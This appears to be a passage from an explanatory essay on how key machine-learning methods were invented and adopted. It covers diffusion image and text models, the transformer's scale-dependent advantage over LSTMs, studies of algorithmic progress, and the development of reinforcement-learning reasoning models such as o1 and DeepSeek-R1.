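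The network was another obstacle. Ho and colleagues assembled theirs from components other researchers had published between 2015 and 2018, including the U-Net design and the transformer's attention layers. Every version they compared used these components, so the comparison doesn't show how much they contributed. Someone could find out by training the 2015 network with the 2020 objective, much as Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's digit reader with modern techniques. If most of the improvement remained, compute and better networks could explain little of it.

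Researchers also had a reason to look elsewhere, because GANs improved quickly after 2014 and produced sharp pictures in a single pass. The 2020 team knew of no earlier demonstration that diffusion could make high-quality images, which suggests that few people had tried hard to do it. Limited compute also made diffusion less appealing, though not impossible, because each picture needed 1,000 passes, but the training objective remains the best-supported explanation for the delay.

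### Adoption

The public image generators of 2022 brought diffusion into wide use. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April and opened it to everyone in September. In August, Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. The DeepMind researcher Dieleman (2026) recalls in *Continuous diffusion language models* that diffusion was then completely taking over image and sound generation. Adoption for images dates to about 2022, a year after diffusion was shown to work at scale and seven years after the idea was first written down.

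Stable Diffusion also gave the variational autoencoder a new role. The encoder compresses a picture 512 pixels wide into a code with 1/48 as many numbers, the diffusion model works on the code, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. This reduced the computation enough for the program to run on a gaming graphics card. Training still took about 150,000 hours of GPU time, so both abundant compute and a method for saving it contributed.

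In early 2024, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) listed video, proteins, new materials and weather forecasting among the successful uses of diffusion models. Some image generation has since moved away from diffusion, however. OpenAI described the generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output one piece after another, as most language models do.

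### Diffusion for text

Diffusion is harder to apply to text because a word can't be slightly noisy in the way a pixel can. The simplest version hides words instead of adding noise. The network learns to guess the hidden words, and it writes by starting with blanks and filling in several at a time. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) begins its account of recent open models with this version. The 2015 paper had already applied diffusion to strings of zeros and ones, but the first attempts at language came in 2021, according to Dieleman.

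Inefficient training held text diffusion models back. In 2023, Ishaan Gulrajani and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one type needed 64 times as much compute as an autoregressive model. Dieleman thinks this may be one reason researchers nearly abandoned that type soon afterwards, though he calls his explanation highly speculative. A 2025 study found a factor of 16 for models that hide words.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check the estimate that diffusion language models need 16 times as much pretraining compute as autoregressive ones. They got a factor of 17.8 with the old scoring method and 12.8 with one that matches how the models write. Newer designs, which write text in blocks, lowered the factor to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and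 3.0 for blocks of four. Part of this improvement comes from making diffusion models less distinct, since a model that writes four tokens at a time is already close to an autoregressive one, which writes one at a time.

More training compute would barely narrow the remaining gap. If the curves that Wang and colleagues fitted held for training runs a million times larger, the factor for blocks of four would fall only from 3.0 to about 2.5. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that the exponent in the waiting-time model is close to zero, so growth in training compute alone would not make developers switch.

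The attraction of text diffusion is speed. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled it up to 100 billion weights in December 2025. In June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma and advertised it as up to four times faster at generating text (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026). Google's team avoided most of the training by converting an existing autoregressive model, using less than a tenth of the text used to train the original. The model produces about 20 tokens per pass and roughly 1,500 per second on one H100 GPU, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026).

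If speed at a given level of ability is a task the field cares about, this is a demonstration at scale, five years after the first attempts to apply diffusion to language. Google still calls the model experimental, and Dieleman wrote in August 2026 that language models remain mostly autoregressive, so the field has not yet adopted diffusion for language.

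## The transformer and the gains that grow with compute

Most autoregressive language models are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The transformer displaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997. Experiments suggest that its advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run, so it might have looked unremarkable on small computers even though it is far better on large ones.

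### From the LSTM to attention

As a recurrent network processes a text, it carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each word to the next. During training, the error signal travels back through every step. If each step halves the signal, only about a millionth of it is left after 20 words, and the network can't learn that an early word matters to a late one.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to prevent this. It has memory cells whose contents mostly carry over from word to word. In the version that became standard, the network works out several gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and updates each cell like this:

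new content = forget gate × old content + input gate × new information

If the old content is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new information is 1, the new content is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 37 per cent of the original content remains after 100 words.

LSTMs still had two weaknesses. Their memory was limited. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that LSTM language models effectively used only about the last 200 tokens. They were also slow to train on GPUs, because an LSTM can't start processing the fiftieth word until it has finished the first 49.

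The first neural translation systems of 2014 had a related problem because they compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. In September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio first described attention for translation, which let the network use the whole original sentence as it produced each word. The network scored every source word for relevance and took an average weighted by those scores. Over the next two years researchers mostly modified the technique or applied it to other tasks, according to the survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), and nearly always combined it with a recurrent network.

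### How the transformer works

Vaswani and his co-authors removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. In a transformer, every token produces three lists of numbers: a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers to other tokens) and a value (the information it passes on). The network compares each query with all the keys and uses the results to average the values:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

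Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each key.

Suppose the network is processing "it" in "the dog crossed the road because it was hungry", and consider only three of the other words. Multiplying the query for "it" by the keys for "dog", "road" and "crossed" gives scores of 4, 2 and 0. If each key has four numbers, the network divides the scores by √4, which leaves 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these into positive weights that add up to 1, here 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are 3, 1 and 0, the output is about 2.2, and most of it comes from "dog".

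The 2017 network did this eight times in parallel in each attention layer, with different learned weights, and passed the results through an ordinary layer. It had a stack of six such blocks to process the sentence and another stack of six to produce the translation. It also added a signal for each token's position, because attention alone ignores word order.

For a text of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, a recurrent layer needs roughly n × d² operations in n consecutive steps. Attention needs roughly n² × d operations, but the number of consecutive steps doesn't depend on n. With 512 numbers per token, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a text of 50 tokens, but more once the text is longer than 512 tokens.

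The transformer suited the hardware of its time, as Hooker's account of the hardware lottery would predict. Vaswani and colleagues scored words by multiplying queries and keys, whereas the 2014 system had used a small extra network. The two methods need similar numbers of operations in theory, but multiplying was much faster in practice because it could use matrix multiplication code that programmers had already optimised. Several teams were trying to avoid step-by-step processing in 2016 and 2017, though only Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer. Shortly before, DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S had replaced recurrent networks with convolutional ones.

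On English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier result, from several networks combined, was 26.36. The larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, using about as much compute as leading single translation models, so the transformer's first description and its demonstration at scale both date to June 2017.

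According to a footnote in "Attention Is All You Need", Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention, and Niki Parmar designed and tested "countless model variants". Proposing the idea took no special amount of compute, but turning it into a system that beat its rivals evidently did.

### Adoption in language and vision

In February 2018 the Allen Institute for AI set records on several language tests with ELMo, which used LSTMs. OpenAI released GPT in June and Google released BERT in October, both transformers. By the time OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, nearly all leading language models were transformers. Language researchers therefore adopted the transformer between 2018 and 2020, probably in 2019.

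Convolutional networks remained standard for longer in vision. In October 2020, Google researchers published the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and treats each square like a word. It did slightly worse than similar convolutional networks when they trained it on ImageNet alone, but better when they first trained it on 300 million pictures. Vision researchers began adopting transformers with this result, although it is hard to say in which year more than half of leading systems used them. In 2022 a team at Meta modernised a convolutional network and found that it could still compete with transformers.

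### Schmidhuber's forerunner of 1991

In his annotated history of the field, Schmidhuber dates the first transformer variant to 1991. That year he described a network that learns to change the weights of a second network. For each input, the first network produces two patterns, now called a key and a value, multiplies them and adds the product to the second network's weights. In 2021 Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed that this method is mathematically the same as a form of attention without the softmax.

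The simplification allows a useful rearrangement:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

On the left, the network compares the query q with each key kᵢ, weights each value vᵢ by the result, and adds them up. On the right, the sum in brackets doesn't involve the query, so the network can add each word's contribution to a single table of weights and then discard the word. This is impossible with softmax, because the weight on one word depends on the scores of all the others.

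The 1991 network has a memory of fixed size, in which stored items blur together as the text gets longer. The 2017 transformer keeps every key and value separately, so it can pick out one word exactly, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The earlier network also lacked the transformer's deep stack of layers and parallel sets of attention weights, and Schmidhuber tested it only on small artificial tasks.

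An engineer could have built a relative of the transformer from Schmidhuber's 1991 report, but not the transformer itself. By the rule used here, the transformer was first written down in 2017, and what researchers now call linear attention was first written down in 1991. The mathematical connection between the two is real, although Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the earlier date.

### Rebuilding ten years of progress from its parts

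Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods had made language models more efficient. They began with ablation experiments, in which they swapped individual components of a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights for older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The target was a loss of 5.3, roughly equivalent to guessing among 200 equally likely tokens. This is poor by modern standards, but every version could reach it.

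Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, which each unit applies to its total input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of marking word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Changing where the network rescales its numbers reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

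The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 predicted an improvement of 3.55 times, but making all four together gave only 1.33 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Testing one component at a time therefore exaggerates each one's contribution.

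They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to see how quickly each improved with compute. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on their text, because language is partly unpredictable, and fitted this curve to the rest:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and a larger α means faster improvement.

| Network | α | Reduction in the avoidable loss from ten times the compute |
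|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Transformer with 2017 components | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the changes since 2017 save roughly the same percentage of compute at every size. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM was 7.9 times at the easy target of 5.3 and 29 times at a harder one. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute and 352 times at 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

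In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) had found a similar pattern in speech at Amazon. Halving the avoidable error took about 64 times as much compute with LSTMs and 34 times as much with transformers, though the LSTMs were better at small sizes. But Gundlach and his co-authors cite a 2022 study of translation that found little difference in how quickly several designs, including one that was partly LSTM, improved with more data.

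Their second scale-dependent method, one whose gain changes with compute, is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan, recommended using most additional compute for a larger model. DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with its Chinchilla model. At the 2023 level of compute, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens of text, while DeepMind's gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. The two rules diverge as compute grows, and by 2023 the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain.

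The other changes together gave a gain of about 2.6 times, mostly from mixture of experts, for which the researchers used other people's estimates. Multiplying the three factors gives a total gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. The total was 6,930 times in the first version of the study. Because the gains multiply, the researchers measure each method's share on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain on that scale, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone accounts for 72 per cent.

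Small models benefited much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained a factor of 20 from better algorithms, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years.

### One growing gain or many new ideas

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress is much higher. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. (This is Anson Ho, not the Ho who led the 2020 work on diffusion.) In the formula, loss depends on a model's size, its training text and its year of publication. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, and extrapolated this to a total gain of about 22,000 times.

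Gundlach and his co-authors compare their total of 3,360 with this figure of 22,000, which is 6.5 times as large. But the 22,000 covers the nine years from 2014, while their total covers eleven. At one halving every eight months, eleven years would give about 93,000, nearly 28 times their total. The annual rates, which are easier to compare, are 2.8 times in the older study and 2.1 times in the newer one.

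Even so, the newer study changes how to interpret an efficiency gain of 2.1 times a year, because a single invention can produce much the same curve as a steady supply of inventions. Suppose researchers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, when the gain is 50, and never improve their algorithms again. The gain would still grow, because compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, which is close to the relationship the fitted curves imply.

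| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the 2018 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50 | 1 |
| 2020 | 101 | 1 |
| 2022 | 205 | 1 |
| 2024 | 415 | 1 |

Algorithms improve by 42 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the transformer. In the fitted curves, too, the efficiency of successive mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers.

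The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) uses a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the eight-month figure is mostly a product of the method. A commenter disagreed because the data include many models trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute, so the formula should have found no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. The commenter added that this reasoning works only in principle, because the newest models also tend to be the largest and the data are very noisy.

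That reservation probably matters more than the defence. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of compute changed over time, and these fitted almost as well as their chosen formula. They estimated the transformer's contribution separately, assuming that it cut loss by the same percentage at every size, and got a gain of 7.2 times, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. If the true gain kept growing, a formula of this kind would attribute much of the growth to time. They warned in 2024 that their extrapolation ignored such effects.

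### Objections and replies

Ho discussed the new study in an essay for Epoch AI in February 2026. He thought it was considerable evidence that gains depend on scale, and said that this dependence, along with better data, made almost all existing estimates misleading, including his own. But he called it heroic to extrapolate over five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the curves might bend in between. He gathered from Hans Gundlach, the study's first author, that the team had lacked the compute for larger runs.

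In the latest version of the study, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger and the curves still matched the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes make up most of the gain. The exact total is therefore very uncertain, but the conclusion that a few methods account for most of the gain is more reliable.

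Better tuning could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, shorter than an LSTM's effective memory. Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs predict the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers do and fall behind on later ones, so the gap might have been larger with longer passages.

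The gap applies to the old LSTM but not to recurrent networks in general. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. Their modern recurrent design, xLSTM, reached a lower loss than a standard transformer at every level of compute. Hochreiter co-wrote the paper, and some of the team work for a company that develops xLSTM, so they are not neutral. But they trained models at sizes for which Gundlach could only extrapolate. The memory in xLSTM is a table of weights built from keys and values, much like Schmidhuber's of 1991, so a descendant of that idea can evidently compete at large scale once it has modern gates, layers and training methods.

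A commenter on Byrnes's post complained that the study had tested only six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. The commenter listed methods from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including a training procedure called Muon, which alone gives a gain of about a factor of two. Gundlach replied that these methods came too late for the study, which covers only 2012 to mid-2023, the period Ho had examined. That explains why the study left them out, but many small improvements before 2023 could still have added up. The study lists this as one explanation for the remaining gap. After the discussion, Byrnes raised his guess for the gain from all improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, from 3 to 5 times to about 10 times.

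Data may be the largest omission. Ho noted that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Byrnes cites Karpathy, who matched OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at about 1/600 the original cost. Byrnes guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8 to the saving, cheaper hardware 6, better algorithms 5 and more efficient code 2.5.

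Gundlach and his co-authors ran no experiments on training data, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. They conclude from other studies that most older collections of web text differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three, though one newer collection may be ten times better. Both their total and Ho's are based on how well models predict text. Carefully chosen training data improves this less than it improves scores on reasoning or knowledge tests. Leaving out data is therefore a minor problem when explaining Ho's figure, but it would be a major problem when explaining why AI systems have become more useful.

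Forethought argues that the study may understate its case. The study counts mixture of experts as a roughly twofold gain at every size, but one later paper estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and both found that the gain grew with compute. These estimates differ too much to settle the size of the effect. Not every method improves with scale, however, and Forethought also cites another study in which filtering the training text helped small training runs but harmed large ones.

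Scale-dependent gains would also weaken Wentworth's argument that banning the largest training runs would slow progress only moderately. If most past gains appeared only in large runs, limiting compute would also slow much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Forethought therefore expects such limits to work better than earlier estimates implied.

### What a transformer could have shown in 1991

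The fitted curves also suggest why nobody took much notice of Schmidhuber's design. Extrapolated to less compute, the curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM does better. A run of that size would have taken well over a year on the workstation LeCun used in 1989, and the transformer would only have matched the LSTM.

This inference extrapolates far below the measured range, because the fits start at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Small changes in the exponents would move the crossing point by a factor of about three in either direction, and the curves may not hold for such tiny networks. The comparison is also indirect, because Schmidhuber's network was not a transformer and the alternatives in 1991 were simpler recurrent networks, which may have been easier to outperform than the LSTM. But transformers were also the weaker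 choice at small sizes in the speech results.

A supercomputer would have helped somewhat. The fastest machines of 1991 could perform a billion FLOP per second, so 10¹³ FLOP would have taken about three hours and 10¹⁵ about twelve days. With 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer would have been several times as efficient as an LSTM, but its predictions would still have been as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens. Probably no one would have given an unproven network twelve days on such a machine for that result.

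A 1991 version could therefore have shown little on the computers Schmidhuber was likely to have, so its obscurity is not evidence that the idea was bad. He still wrote the idea down even though compute was scarce.

A lack of compute is a poorer explanation for the delay in the last few years before 2017. A short extrapolation of the same curves already gives the transformer a gain of about 20 times at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the compute AlexNet used in 2012. Researchers in 2012 more likely lacked the design than the hardware. Attention for translation came two years later, and they took another three years to remove the recurrent network it was built on.

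## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model, nearly always a transformer, that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released R1 and k1.5, which roughly matched o1, and published their methods. Both teams already knew that OpenAI had succeeded, which makes the shared date less striking as an example of simultaneous discovery.

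### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For a reasoning model, the training starts from an ordinary language model and repeats three steps:

- The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its working and a final answer.
- A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For programming problems, it runs tests on the code.
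- The training program makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), decides how strongly to push each attempt with this formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the problem is 17 × 6 and the model makes four attempts. The first splits the product into 60 + 42 and correctly gets 102. The second makes the same split but adds up to 92, and the other two guess 96 and 112. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The training program penalises the second attempt even though its first step was good, but the split's total advantage across the two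 attempts is still positive, at 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15. Over thousands of problems, training makes useful steps more likely and careless ones less likely, although nobody marks the working.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all four succeed.

In 1992, Ronald Williams, a co-author of the 1986 backpropagation letter, published the basic rule for making rewarded actions more likely. Variational autoencoders made this kind of noisy estimator unnecessary for their own training, but it is hard to avoid here because a verdict of right or wrong can't be differentiated. The usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO needs less computation because it uses the group average instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a carefully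 tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO was probably convenient rather than essential.

### From STaR to o1

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) described a simpler version of the loop. The program kept only the attempts that reached the right answer, retrained the original model on them, and used the improved model to generate the next attempts. When the model failed a problem, the program gave it the answer and prompted it to produce working that led there. *STaR* noted that the loop approximates reinforcement learning and cited expert iteration, a 2017 technique, as an inspiration.

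The experiments used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights. Its score on grade-school word problems rose from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent. On common-sense questions it scored 72.5 per cent, almost the same as a version of GPT-3 that was about 30 times larger and trained to answer directly. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve even on addition.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024. Training with GRPO raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on the grade-school problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on a harder set. These useful but modest gains gave little indication of the progress that followed seven months later.

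OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) demonstrated reinforcement learning for reasoning at scale. The company's new model, o1, solved 74 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Its previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12 per cent. With more reinforcement learning and more time to think about each problem, o1's score kept rising.

The first written description is harder to date. An engineer could have built a kind of reasoning model from the STaR paper, so 2022 is a reasonable date for the general method. If learning from failed attempts is essential, the date is arguably 2024.

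| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI |
| November 2024 | k0-math | Moonshot AI |
| November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google |
| January 2025 | R1 and k1.5 | DeepSeek and Moonshot AI |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |
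| June 2025 | Magistral | Mistral |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |

Most leading developers had a reasoning model by the end of February 2025, so adoption came about three years after STaR and within six months of o1. The method then spread beyond problems with a single right answer. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's report on its July 2025 model, describes using reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks that it carries out with software tools in real and simulated environments.

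The core algorithm, GRPO, is still in use. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (October 2026) uses it as the baseline for a variant that scored 6.0 points higher across five mathematics tests in nearly the same training time. The supply of suitable problems has also become a constraint, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) reviews ways to train models when such problems are scarce.

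### Whether R1 and k1.5 are a multiple

The two methods are alike in most of the ways that matter.

| | R1 | k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model plus thousands of worked examples (none for the first version, R1-Zero) | Model trained on a small set of long worked examples |
| Baseline for rewards | Average of the group | Average of the group |
| Second network to predict rewards | No | No |
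| Tree search during training | Tried and dropped | Not used |
| Checker for mathematics | Fixed rules | Includes a trained model |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| AIME 2024 score | 79.8% | 77.5% |

The update rules differ in detail, since k1.5 uses a form of mirror descent, but both teams arrived at methods with long written reasoning, rewards for the final answer and few other components. The reports came out together, so neither team could have copied a finished method from the other's report.

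Both teams had seen o1, however. *DeepSeek-R1* calls it the first reasoning model and compares R1 with it throughout. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) says that earlier published work had not produced competitive results, and it also compares its model with o1. Flood Sung, one of the Kimi researchers, recalled in January 2025 that a colleague had found more than a year earlier that small models did better at arithmetic when they wrote out their working at length. The company had not pursued this, mainly because of the cost, and Sung reconsidered because of o1.

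R1 and k1.5 therefore count as independent of each other but not of o1. Commentators at the time mostly treated them as followers. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* credits o1 with pioneering the approach, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* calls R1 a replication in its title. The shared date is also less remarkable than it looks, because both teams were reacting to the same announcement 130 days earlier, much as the captioning groups of 2014 were building on the same recent results. Both may also have wanted to publish before the Chinese New Year holiday at the end of January.

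DeepSeek has a better claim to partial independence. It published GRPO seven months before o1, and it released R1-Lite-Preview only 69 days after o1-preview, which would be very fast for a team starting from nothing. But a commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024) noted soon afterwards that nobody outside DeepSeek and OpenAI knew whether they were using the same algorithm.

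The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model Alibaba released in August 2024, "prior to the launch" of o1 on 12 September. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own chat version. The quoted phrase could date either the experiment or the base model. If DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's launch, it found the essential effect independently, although on a small scale. But the phrase seems more likely to date the base model, because the stated purpose was to use one that could not have seen any reasoning model's output, and this required only that the base model be older than o1.

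### What a public success gives to imitators

OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the training data and o1's raw reasoning, and cited "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the reasoning from users. Competitors could still learn from the announcement that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model's written reasoning, that the gains were large, and that they continued as compute grew. OpenAI also published the full reasoning for several problems, so readers could see the model identify a mistake and try another approach.

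Such hints can save a team months of work. Suppose a team has five plausible ways to improve reasoning, each takes three months to test properly, and exactly one works. Testing them in random order, the team would take nine months on average to find it. If a rival's announcement identifies the right one, the team needs only three months, even if the announcement contains no instructions. Without the announcement, the team also wouldn't know that any of the five worked, and might reasonably stop after two failures.

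Chinese researchers at a closed meeting six days after R1's release similarly estimated that followers need about a tenth as much compute as pioneers, because pioneers have to train many unsuccessful models (notes translated by Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, in *DeepSeek*).

The announcement of o1 left DeepSeek with much to work out. DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. It also tried the kind of tree search that had worked in Go, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Both techniques were popular guesses about how o1 worked. DeepSeek therefore solved a real research problem, although it already knew that a solution existed.

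Some critics suspected DeepSeek of copying more directly, by training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies doing this deliberately, but its paper says the web pages used to train the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those pages date from July 2024 or earlier, so they cannot have included o1's reasoning. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face says that he can't be certain about R1, but that other laboratories' replications suggest the recipe works without such data. The base model may still have gained some of its ability from the output of OpenAI's earlier models.

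### How secrecy changes the dates

According to the public record, OpenAI was first, in September 2024. But Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve grade-school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 that the project was now called Strawberry. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* also uses that name for o1. If Q* already used the method, the discovery is at least ten months older than the announcement. The Sequoia page describes combining language models with this kind of reinforcement learning as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories, so others may have had early versions too.

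Secrecy can make discoveries made years apart look simultaneous. Three companies might, for example, find the same method in 2022, 2023 and 2024 and tell nobody. When one of them launches a product that uses it, the others have less reason to keep the method secret, and their customers expect a similar product, so they launch their own within five months. Historians would see three launches in half a year, although the discoveries were spread over two years.

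Secrecy can make independent discovery look like imitation. If two companies find a method in the same month, and one announces it while the other keeps quiet until its product is ready a year later, the second looks like an imitator. Google's reasoning model came out three months after o1. Google may have copied the idea quickly or worked on it in parallel for years, and we can't determine which from the dates alone.

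We can't correct for either error by assuming a typical delay, because companies choose when to publish, and a competitor's launch is one of their main reasons for publishing. Dated notebooks, internal reports or court documents would help. Companies released these reasoning models over the eight months from September 2024 to the spring of 2025, but for now those dates are poor evidence of when their researchers thought of them.

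### What the training cost

The reinforcement learning was cheap compared with training the base model, DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero trained for 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $202,000 at rental prices. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, so R1-Zero used less than 4 per cent as many. Training R1, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000 in total, excluding the base model and experiments with smaller models.

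If a lack of compute explains the delay, it must therefore be mainly the compute needed to train the base model. At six FLOP per active weight per token, DeepSeek-V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the outside estimates for GPT-4. OpenAI could have trained a base model that large in 2022, two years before it announced o1. Two years is a short delay, and Q* suggests the true delay was even less.

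Experiments on smaller models show why the base model matters. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It also trained another copy of the original model by distillation, which here means ordinary training on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1.

| Model with 32 billion weights | AIME 2024 | Programming test (LiveCodeBench) |
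|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| Alibaba's own QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 57.2% |

The smaller model could evidently carry out much better reasoning than it could discover on its own. The comparison does not hold compute equal, because the distilled model benefited from all the compute DeepSeek had used on R1. But it suggests that researchers who worked only with small models would have underestimated the method.

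DeepSeek nearly made this mistake. Its first experiments used models with 7 and 16 billion weights, which began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer and made no real progress on the AIME. Only larger models showed substantial gains. This fits Branwen's view of small experiments better than Wentworth's. But *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, gives Wentworth some support. It found that short runs of a stable recipe predict the results of much longer ones. Small experiments may be enough to improve a known method even if they are a poor way to discover one.

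### How good the base model must be

Qwen2-Math-7B improved a great deal with only 7 billion weights, so size can't be the whole explanation. It probably produced more correct answers at the start for reinforcement learning to build on, because Alibaba had trained it on a very large amount of mathematical text.

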